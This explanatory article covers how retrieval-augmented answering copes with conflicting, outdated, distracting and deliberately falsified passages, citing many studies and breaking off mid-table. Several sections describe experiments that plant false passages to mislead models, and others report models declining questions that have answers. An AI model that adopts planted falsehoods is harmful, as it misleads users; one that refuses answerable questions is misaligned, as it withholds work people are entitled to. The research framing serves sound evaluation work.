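# Why retrieval-augmented answers go wrong when sources disagree, and whether repeated retrieval corrects them

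## How retrieval-augmented answering works and how sources can disagree

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and gives what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work this way. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and meant it to fix some known weaknesses of language models that answer without searching.

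A model without documents answers from its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and can state unaided. If asked who the men's football world champions are, a model whose training ended in 2025 will probably name Argentina, the winners in 2022. Lewis and colleagues argued that this memory is hard to revise or extend, that it is hard to see where an answer came from, and that models sometimes make things up. Documents outside the model are easier to work with because people can read and replace them.

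To test whether replacing the documents changes the answers, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders' posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their system who held each post, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date in turn. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. With the copy from the other date, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. So the answers followed the documents, at least with BART-large, a small model from that time. But each copy of Wikipedia came from a single date. A search of the open web can return pages from both dates at once, and the test did not cover that case.

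### One question through a single pass

Suppose we put the football question to a system that searches a collection of news articles. The right answer has been Spain since 19 July 2026, when Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in extra time, as PBS News reported in *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026). The collection also holds many articles from the years before that match, which call Argentina the champions.

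Before anyone asks a question, the system splits articles into passages, because whole articles are clumsy units for a search. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The default in OpenAI's *Vector Stores* documentation is 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbouring passages. Even with overlap, cutting at a fixed length can break a text off in mid-thought, a weakness that Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. A passage can also lose its date. If a 2023 article gives the date in its first line and mentions "the world champions, Argentina" forty lines later, the passage containing that phrase may have no sign of its age.

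An embedding model then turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too. It scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors, which it computes by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the results. Unlike keyword search, which matches the words themselves, this kind of search can find a passage that shares no words with the question, as happens with the top result in an example from OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide.

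The system sorts the passages by score and keeps the highest-scoring few, the "top k". Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10, and OpenAI's search returns at most 10 results unless the developer asks for more. The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether the passage is true. A 2023 article calling Argentina the world champions may resemble the question just as closely as a 2026 article calling Spain the champions. The top k may include both articles or only one.

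Last, the model writes an answer from the question and the passages that survived. In one version of the 2020 system this step has an explicit formula, and it is worth a look because it makes plain what happens when passages disagree:

$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z|x)\, p(y|x,z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ a possible answer and $z$ a passage. The model estimates how likely the answer is given each passage separately, and the system adds up the results, weighting each by the passage's retrieval score. Suppose k is 2, the 2023 article has weight 0.6 and the 2026 match report has weight 0.4, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever team the passage names as champion and almost none to the other. Argentina then ends up with about 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and Spain with about 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. These weights are made up, but in the real formula they also come from how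 well each passage matches the question, and no term compares one passage with another. Systems now usually put all the passages into the context, the text that the model sees when it answers, so the model could in principle compare them, though it may not do so well.

### Searching once, searching again, and being right

The procedure just described is single-pass RAG. The system searches once, fetches ten passages about the world champions, and answers from them. Some single-pass systems run more than one query. According to OpenAI's documentation, its file-search tool can break a complex question into several searches and run them in parallel. This is still a single pass because no search uses the results of another.

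In iterative retrieval, the system searches in several rounds, and the results of one round shape the next query. A system might find that Spain won the final, then search for the name of Spain's coach. A search agent is a model that itself chooses what to search for, when to search again and when to answer. For example, it might find an undated article about the champions and look up the date of the last final without being told to. Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from other systems by who controls the sequence of steps. In an agent, the model decides the sequence at run time, while in other systems the designer fixes it in advance, including any loops.

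The main reason to search more than once is to answer multi-hop questions, which require linking facts from several documents, with each link called a hop. An example is "Where was the coach of the men's world champions born?" The question names neither Spain nor the coach, and a useful search for the birthplace needs the coach's name. In *SoK*, a review of agentic systems, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) make the general point that what a later step needs to look up depends on what an earlier step worked out, so a search that runs before any reasoning cannot target it.

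Sufficient evidence is retrieved text from which a reader can work out the correct answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example that requires two passages. If one says that Bob's mother is Alice and another says that all of Alice's children were born in New York, a reader can work out where Bob was born. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York would not be enough. Their measure, called sufficient context, is looser in that the text has to support a plausible answer, which may be false. A lone 2023 article naming Argentina as champions would therefore pass. They chose this definition partly because a system in use has no answer key to check against. They also allow that contradictory text may count as insufficient, so cases with conflicting sources can fall into either category, and the rate of sufficient context alone may not reveal them.

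An answer is grounded if the retrieved documents support it, and correct if it is true of the world. The answer "Argentina" is grounded in the 2023 article but has been incorrect since July 2026. If a model saw only the 2023 article and answered "Spain", it would be correct but ungrounded. Scores often measure only one of these properties. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a faithfulness score, which is the share of an answer's claims that the given evidence supports, and they note that an accurate answer can score low on it. Accuracy scores, in turn, can count ungrounded answers as correct. On one set of questions, the 2020 system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

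### Three kinds of inconsistency

Retrieved documents can contradict each other, as the 2023 article and the 2026 match report do when both reach the top k. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi et al., 2024) traces such contradictions to two main causes, misinformation and outdated information.

Documents can also contradict the model's parametric memory, even when they agree among themselves. In the World Cup example from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), the model's memory has Argentina as the winner and the new text reports Spain's win. The answer should then follow the document, but if someone has planted a false statement in the text, it should follow the memory. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 openly available models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B, prompts containing a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a request for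 the fact. Averaged over six types of fact, the models kept to the remembered answer 24% of the time, and larger models tended to do so more often. Some of the low figures arose because GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not say who wrote the books in the test even without a false prompt, so there was no memory for the prompt to contradict. The same document can therefore conflict with one model's memory and not with another's.

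The remaining kind of disagreement can occur without any contradiction inside the context, because the search may return different documents when a question is reworded. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland had a language model paraphrase questions from six datasets, then compared the top five Wikipedia passages retrieved for each wording. They measured overlap by dividing the number of passages two searches shared by the number of distinct passages the searches returned in total. Two searches with three passages in common, for example, score 3/7, or 43%. The average scores ranged from 27% to 52%.

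Retrieving different passages doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, since both sets may support the same fact or two compatible ones. Differences in the passages also explain only part of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the same passages for every wording of the multi-hop questions in the MuSiQue dataset, a model judge's score for agreement between the answers rose from 48 to only 70 out of 100. Xu and colleagues describe a similar instability in models that use no documents. Retrieval adds a danger that the user cannot see, because one wording may bring up only articles about Argentina and another only articles about Spain, and each set looks consistent on its own. Iterative retrieval relies on this sensitivity to wording, because a new query is useful only if it brings back something new.

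### Five categories and the right response to each

When retrieved documents give different answers, the right response depends on why they differ. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions, most with about nine or ten Google results. They asked trained annotators to sort the questions into five categories and defined an expected response for each category, based on how a person would usually handle the case.

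| Category | Questions | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? Sources give "Wednesday 10th April 1912" and "April 1912". | Answer directly, without hedging. |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? It depends on the city. | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate. |
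| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? Some sources recommend it and one advises against it. | Report the disagreement and summarize each side neutrally. |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? Sources give 35, 37 and 38. | Give the most recent figure, with the older ones as an optional extra. |
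| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One source gives 30 May 2017, the date of the last episode, in place of 4 April. | Ignore the false source and answer from reliable ones. |

Picking one answer suits the first category and the last two, but for complementary information it leaves out true answers. When asked who has the biggest airport, one model named King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia, which is the largest by land area, and omitted Atlanta's, which handles the most passengers. Cattan and colleagues counted that as a failure although the statement was accurate. Picking one answer about fasting and diabetes is worse, because it presents an open medical question as settled.

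The opposite policy, reporting every answer, fails too. One response about *Prison Break* gave both dates, each with a citation, although only one was correct. In the table, 230 of the 458 questions call for more than one answer or viewpoint and 228 have a single correct answer, so either policy would be wrong for about half. These proportions depend on how Cattan and colleagues chose their questions, so they do not show how common each category is in ordinary searches. Misinformation may be rare in their set because search engines rank unreliable pages lower.

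A system therefore has to recognize the category from unlabeled passages before it can respond well. Telling complementary information from conflicting opinions requires judging whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers. Short extracts make this harder. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look contradictory, but the full articles show that the dates refer to different events in the company's history. Cattan and colleagues had to get longer passages from the web pages, and even with those, the best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the right category only 65% of the time.

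Yang and colleagues use six types of conflict. One of them, granularity, covers compatible answers that differ in how specific they are, such as a broad syndrome and the particular infection behind it. Cattan and colleagues would classify most such cases as no conflict. Both schemes recognize that some disagreements have one right answer and others call for a balanced account, and that distinction matters more here than the number of types.

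In the football question, the sources disagree because some are outdated, and the correct answer is Spain. If the first search found only old articles, a second might find the match report. If the match report is already in the context next to an article naming Argentina, the system has the information it needs, and it is much less clear what another search would add. We therefore need to explain both why a single retrieval pass fails and which of its failures further rounds can correct.

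## Missing, irrelevant and misleading passages in a single pass

When a single pass gives a wrong answer, either the passages lacked what the model needed, or they had it and the model went wrong anyway. If S stands for the case in which the evidence is sufficient, the chance of a wrong answer is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(S)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid S) + P(\text{not }S)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid \text{not }S)$$

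This follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for every system, and only the numbers differ. Suppose the search finds sufficient evidence for 70% of questions (S = 0.7), and the model answers wrongly 10% of the time when it has that evidence and 50% of the time when it doesn't. The model then answers 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 22% of questions wrongly. If a better search raises S to 90%, this falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 14%. Even if the search always found sufficient evidence, the model would still answer 10% wrongly. Abstentions don't count as wrong here, so a system could get a low error rate by declining to answer most questions.

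### How often models are wrong with and without sufficient evidence

These numbers depend on judging, for each question, whether the retrieved text was sufficient. Joren and colleagues did this by hand for 115 pairs of a question and a context. They deliberately made the set hard, with contexts that often name the person or thing asked about without answering the question. They then looked for a model to do the labelling. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time. Labels based on whether the text contained the reference answer matched 81% of the time. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes that the labels have only two values, although retrieved text may cover only part of a question.

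The context was sufficient for 63 of the 115 pairs. The table shows how five models from 2024 did on those 63, in percent. The last column applies the formula to the other 52 pairs.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 26.1 |
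| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 | 29.6 |

Better retrieval would help these models in different ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rarely wrong with sufficient evidence and often wrong without it, so perfect retrieval would cut its error rate from about 18% to 3%. GPT-4o was wrong almost equally often with and without sufficient evidence, so perfect retrieval would barely change its error rate and would mostly turn abstentions into right answers. These estimates are based on small numbers, though, and GPT-4o's 15.4% error rate is eight wrong answers out of 52.

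Joren and colleagues also ran the models on larger sets of questions, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the text was sufficient to answer each one. In MuSiQue the text was insufficient for 55% of questions, even though the passages come with the dataset. Yet GPT-4o answered 61% of those questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro about half. Joren and colleagues examined such cases and found several explanations. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess was often right. For others, the text supplied one of the facts needed and the model supplied the rest from memory, or the model already knew the answer. A system that abstained whenever the evidence was insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

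The same readiness to fill gaps also produces wrong answers, and retrieval may encourage it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and on 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's only from 34% to 31%. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any text may make a model more confident. Further training did not fix this in Mistral 7B, the one small model they tried. They trained it on 2,000 examples, including 400 with insufficient context whose answers they had changed to "I don't know". Its abstentions on MuSiQue then fell from 12% to 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%. A separate rule did help. It combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and abstained when the combined score was low. This raised the share of right answers by 2–10% among the questions the models still answered.

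*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with a sufficient and an insufficient context, and reports that existing models still tend to answer when the context is insufficient. Some of the latest models also decline questions that have answers. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on satellite images and always allows "insufficient evidence" as an answer. Ten models each gave that answer in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct. But GPT-6 Astra also gave it in 39% of runs on one group of questions that did have answers, mostly without having looked at an image. It declined 25 of those questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. *EarthRecord* doesn't test text retrieval, so these rates may not apply to RAG.

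### Where the evidence gets lost

Evidence can drop out at several points between the collection and the model. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built a system like those companies use to find out where this happens. It includes a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages and drops those it ranks low. They ran the system on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and a model judge marked 832 of the answers wrong. An automatic classifier assigned each wrong answer to one of four stages, within which they distinguish sixteen types of error, including those below.

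| Stage | Example of an error | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking (cutting documents into passages) | The question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the reason says "the country" and never names it, so the search missed it. | 239 |
| Retrieval | The question was about financing at two companies. All the top passages concerned one of them. | 262 |
| Reranking | The question was which of two defendants got the longer sentence. The reranker dropped the passage about one of them. | 59 |
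| Generation | The question was which of two companies cut its liabilities more. The model added two figures together and reported $50 million in place of $30 million. | 272 |

Errors in chunking, retrieval and reranking, which leave the model without sufficient evidence, make up 560 of the 832 errors, or about two-thirds. The classifier labels an error as a generation error only when enough of the relevant passages reached the model, so generation errors mostly belong to the part of the formula that better retrieval can't affect.

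Leung and colleagues then improved the early stages by splitting documents at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length, retrieving more passages, and giving more of them to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Errors from chunking, retrieval and reranking fell from 560 to 246, while generation errors rose slightly from 272 to 288. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula, and generation now accounted for more than half of the remaining errors.

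The split between stages is approximate. The researchers classified 377 errors by hand, and the automatic classifier picked the same stage for 58% of them. The researchers attributed 161 errors to retrieval and 93 to generation, while the classifier attributed 127 to retrieval and 122 to generation. If the researchers were right, missing evidence causes a larger share of errors than the table shows.

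The wording of a question also affects whether the system retrieves the evidence at all. The Capital One study found that rewording often changes which Wikipedia passages come back. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) linked this to unstable answers. They tested models no newer than Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice factual questions, and counted an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen wordings gave the same result at least 80% of the time. Adding passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia made more answers consistently right, but it also made many consistently wrong answers unstable. Rewording changed the retrieved document most often for the questions with unstable answers. An automatic paraphraser reworded the questions and nobody checked that the meaning stayed the same, so some of the changes in answer may have been justified.

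The problem extends beyond keyword search. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) covers twelve systems, built from four retrievers and three language models, and reports that slight changes to a query could greatly change performance. P(S) is therefore an average over wordings as well as over questions. Two people can ask the same question in different words, and the system may retrieve the evidence for only one of them. In one respect, an error that depends on wording does less harm than a consistent one, because rephrasing the question may expose it.

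### Distractors and position

Even when the search finds the right passage, it usually returns others too. Distractors are passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer, and they can draw a model away from evidence it already has. Early studies of such noise had mixed results. In 2023 a team led by Freda Shi added irrelevant sentences to maths problems, which often caused models to make mistakes. In 2024 a team led by Florin Cuconasu found that distractors lowered accuracy, but some passages unrelated to the question improved it. *MUDDLE* (2026) summarizes this history.

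Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned distraction into a number. They give a model a question $q$ and one irrelevant passage $p$, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

Passages with a distracting effect above 0.8 count as hard distractors, and those below 0.2 as weak ones. One question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. One distractor says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its distracting effect was 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.04 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Given both this passage and one with the correct answer, Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit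 II*.

Placing a hard distractor next to the right passage lowered the accuracy of the seven open models by 6 to 11 percentage points, while a weak one lowered it by 0.5 to 5 points. Model size gave limited protection, since Llama-3.3-70B still fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

Better search doesn't remove the problem, because a distractor reaches the top k by resembling the question. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages from stronger retrievers were more distracting than those from weaker ones, and that adding a reranker made the ones near the top even more distracting. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages for over 60% of questions. The example at the start of this section kept the model's error rates fixed as search improved, but harder distractors could raise them.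 If S rises to 90% but the error rate with sufficient evidence also rises, from 10% to 15%, then 18.5% of answers are wrong instead of 14%.

Text unrelated to the question can also do harm, at least in small models. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured the score a model gives to "Berlin" as the next word after "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the score. A single random word hardly changed it, and "The capital of France is Paris" raised it, although it doesn't contain the answer either. In five open models, the newest of them Qwen2.5-7B, they traced part of the loss to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. These heads gave some of their attention to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less support for the right answer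 from the question itself. Stopping about ten heads per model from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, averaged over four tasks. Combining passages can also cause errors, and *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes cases in which each passage alone led the model to the right answer but all of them together led to a wrong one.

The order of the passages can matter too. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the one relevant passage to different places in the context and found that accuracy was highest when it came first or last. Researchers call this the "lost in the middle" effect. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) recounts that the study tested models of that time, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3.

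The position of the relevant passage seems to matter little in ordinary retrieval. Cuconasu and colleagues repeated the test with five passages and Qwen 2.5 7B, and accuracy was 80.8% with the relevant passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. Hard distractors were also more harmful at the beginning and end than in the middle. Real search results tend to put the right passage and the hard distractors near the top together, so moving the top passages to a favoured position gives both more influence on the answer. With real results arranged in five orders, including a random one, Llama-3.3-70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5%, and no order was reliably better than random.

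Some newer models show little position effect even in long documents. In *MGAL* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy was 80.4% when the relevant paragraph was at the beginning, 78.9% in the middle and 80.2% at the end, although GLM-4.5 dropped from 72.1% at the beginning to 64.4% in the middle. Accuracy drops much more when the task itself is in the middle. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Kimi K2.5 solved only 40% of maths problems placed in the middle of 8,000 tokens of other text, and a Qwen model solved 4%. Repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models to within four points of their usual accuracy. A RAG system normally puts the question in a fixed place and moves only the passages, so this failure should be easy to avoid.

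### Passages that give the wrong answer

A passage can also contain an answer that is false, and Joren and colleagues' measure would still count such a context as sufficient. To see whether models handle this differently from missing evidence, Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models: Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The questions came from Natural Questions, which mostly needs a single fact, and HotpotQA, which needs several. Each context had five passages, in one of four conditions:

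- Intact: all five passages support the right answer.
- Degraded: three support it and two are distractors.
- Missing: all five are distractors.
- Misleading: one passage has a wrong name, date or number in place of the right answer, and the other four are distractors.

In one example, the singer of a song is changed from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, and the rest of the passage stays the same. Not every answer could be replaced cleanly, so the misleading condition covered 532 of the 1,000 questions.

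When told to abstain if the context did not contain enough information, the models answered at most 1% of questions with missing evidence. With misleading evidence, they answered 42% on average, from 14% for Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA to 74% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient only reduced the share answered from 42% to 38%. The instruction to abstain also reduced the share of questions they answered with intact evidence from 92% to 79%, and almost half of the answers they withheld had been correct without it.

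The instruction fails because it only has the model check whether the context contains enough information to answer. That check works when no passage mentions an answer, but a false passage does contain enough information, so a model that follows the instruction will answer. The models did better on HotpotQA, perhaps because a swapped name there can break the link between two facts. Setiawan suggests that the models notice this inconsistency without recognizing the error.

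Abstaining is a debatable standard here. Setiawan treats it as the only correct response to the misleading context, but the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly without documents, and none of the other four passages contradicted the false one. A careful reader who had never heard the song and had only these five passages would probably also say Anne Archer. If so, the experiment shows a limit on what any reader can detect from a single set of passages at least as much as a weakness in the models.

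One way around this is to use the model's memory as a second source. Setiawan had the models answer both with and without the passages, and abstain if the two answers differed and they were fairly confident in the one from memory. This cut the answers to misleading contexts from 42% to 13%, but it also made the models abstain on half of the questions they had answered correctly from intact evidence. The check would go wrong whenever the model's memory is out of date. For example, a model whose memory has Argentina as world champions would reject a correct report that Spain had won.

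Misleading passages can change a model's answer even when it knows the right one. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. It counted only questions that each model answered correctly without any context. False passages moved the models to the wrong answer 75% of the time. Passages that were true but about the wrong year, place or person misled them 29% of the time. One such passage gave California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question asked about 2015. OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of the 29%, and the other five models averaged 21%. An old article about Argentina's title misleads in the same way, but the passages in *MisleadQA* always state the date or place they refer to, and real passages may not.

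The models often failed to notice the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues asked separately whether such a passage applied to the question, the models correctly said no in only 62% of cases. Even in those cases, they chose the wrong answer 20% of the time when they had to answer from the passage. An instruction to use only applicable passages, and to abstain if there were none, cut the 29% to 15%. But the models mostly abstained instead of correcting their wrong answers, and they also abstained on questions they had answered correctly, so correct answers fell from 57% to 7%. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 99% to 91% when the context contained only the right passage. These were fairly small models answering without a reasoning step, and larger ones may do better. The most direct way to expose a false passage is to find another that contradicts it, but then the model has to choose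 between the two.

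## How a model chooses between contradictory documents

When retrieved passages contradict each other, the model has only those passages and its own memory to decide between them. Researchers have isolated several cues that sway its choice, only some of which are good evidence that an answer is true. The model is more likely to choose an answer that matches its memory, appears in more passages, is repeated in the same words, or comes from a passage that names a respected source. The passage's position in the context and its similarity to the question can also matter.

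### The model's own memory

The simplest conflict is between one document and what the model remembers. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. The researchers first asked each question without a document to learn what the model remembered, then supplied a document in which they had altered the answer. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and gave names slight, significant or comical changes. For example, Miami might become Fort Lauderdale, the invented Marisole, or Miameme.

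When its memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time. GPT-3.5 did so 63% of the time and Claude Opus 31%, the lowest rate among the six models, all from 2024 or earlier. When their memory was wrong and the document was right, the six models used the document 79% to 90% of the time. Leaning towards documents is sensible if most documents are right, and Wu and colleagues point out that their set contains far more errors than a normal search would return.

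The models followed a document less often the further its answer lay from their own. From memory, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o changed its answer to 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This tendency protects users from absurd errors but does little about plausible ones, which users are also less likely to catch.

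A model was also less likely to follow the document when it gave its remembered answer a higher probability. For every extra 10 points of probability, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used this to design a rule in which the model answers the question with and without the document, and the answer with the higher probability is kept. Answers drawn from a document nearly always get a high probability, so the rule worked better when they compared percentiles instead of raw probabilities. GPT-4o's accuracy then rose from 62% to 75% on questions where the document or the memory was right. However, it also kept a wrong remembered answer over a correct document more often, 8.5% of the time instead of 2.1%.

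Other studies of the same conflict report very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time, with one by Jian Xie and colleagues, in which they followed the document 96% of the time. The quality of the evidence accounts for the gap, because Longpre's team had swapped a name in an existing passage, while Xie's had used fluent text that argued for the false answer. A single figure for how often models follow documents therefore means little without a description of the documents.

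Instructions also affect whether a model adopts a false answer, as *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) shows with newer models and new questions. Lai and Huang had Gemini 3 Flash write a true passage, a false one and an uninformative one for each of 3,629 questions about dated news events. One planted false answer was that Joe Biden chose Julián Castro as health secretary in December 2020. The "ordinary" prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. The "checking" prompt told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from the passage or abstain. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the planted answer, for events before and after its training data ended.

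| Model | Before, ordinary prompt | Before, checking prompt | After, ordinary prompt | After, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 94.2 |

GPT-5.1 could answer 78% of the questions about earlier events without any passage, and with the ordinary prompt it resisted more than half of the false passages. It had almost no knowledge of later events, and there it adopted 92% of the planted answers. These percentages cover all questions, including those the model could not answer without a passage, so they are not comparable with the ClashEval figures.

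The prompt to check the passage made matters worse because it also ranked the passage above the model's knowledge. Lai and Huang separated the two instructions on 902 of the later questions. Ranking the passage first without a check made models adopt false answers more often, and adding the check then reduced this in all five models they compared. The checking prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages about earlier events from 92% to 63%, almost entirely because the model abstained.

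A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first, recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the right answers that the checking prompt had displaced. But the models' training data covered these events. Like Setiawan's check against memory, this prompt would fail where the model's memory is out of date.

Stronger models still follow plausible documents most of the time. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on specialist questions in health, economics and psychology. The study kept only the 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help, and used a language model to write an article supporting a plausible wrong answer to each. After reading the articles, the models chose the wrong answer in most cases. The GPT and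 Claude models kept their correct answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). On an older set of questions with blatantly false passages, the models mostly resisted, much as the 2024 models had resisted a tenfold drug dose.

### Why counting pages misleads

A model with no memory of the answer has to compare the documents with each other. The simplest method is to count how many support each answer, which ignores how reliable each document is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, which we think equally likely before reading anything. Three web pages give X, and each is right 70% of the time. An official register that is right 95% of the time gives Y. A count favours X by three to one.

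If the pages are independent, each one multiplies the odds of X by 0.7/0.3, and the register multiplies them by 0.05/0.95:

$$\frac{P(X)}{P(Y)} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 12.7 \times 0.053 \approx 0.67$$

Odds of 0.67 are a probability of 0.67/1.67, or about 40%. Even with three independent pages supporting it, X is less likely than Y, because the register is stronger evidence than those pages combined. A fourth independent page would raise the probability of X to about 61%.

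If the three pages all copied one source, they are all right or all wrong, so they count as one page. The odds of X are then 2.33 × 0.053 ≈ 0.12, a probability of about 11%. More copies would not change this.

A reader usually does not know whether pages copied each other. If there is a 50% chance that they did, the probability of X is only about 14%, much closer to the 11% for copied pages than to the 40% for independent ones. Three weak pages that are all wrong are much more likely to have copied one another than to have erred separately, so their agreement is easy to explain even if X is false. A modest suspicion of copying therefore removes most of the value of the extra pages.

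Choosing correctly between contradictory pages requires knowing how reliable each page is and where it got its information. Counting the pages that support each answer doesn't show either, and further searching can make the count more misleading if it mainly retrieves more copies. People can also copy a claim in good faith. For more than three years, every page that named Argentina as the reigning World Cup champion was correct, and an index may hold far more of those pages than reports from July 2026.

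### How models respond to numbers and repetition

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested models on 1,635 yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Each question came with an average of nine paragraphs, taken from Google searches for both answers and shown without web addresses or dates. Given all the paragraphs, the models sided with the majority on 68% to 73% of questions. This is only weak evidence that models count the paragraphs on each side, because what they learned in training comes partly from the same web and may already agree with the majority. Reading the paragraphs changed the models' answers on only 10% to 22% of questions.

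A sharper experiment gave each model only paragraphs that opposed its original answer. These were either taken from different web pages or paraphrased from a single page by a GPT-4o model. All four models changed their answers more often when given the paraphrases.

| Model | Changed by distinct pages | Changed by paraphrases of one page |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
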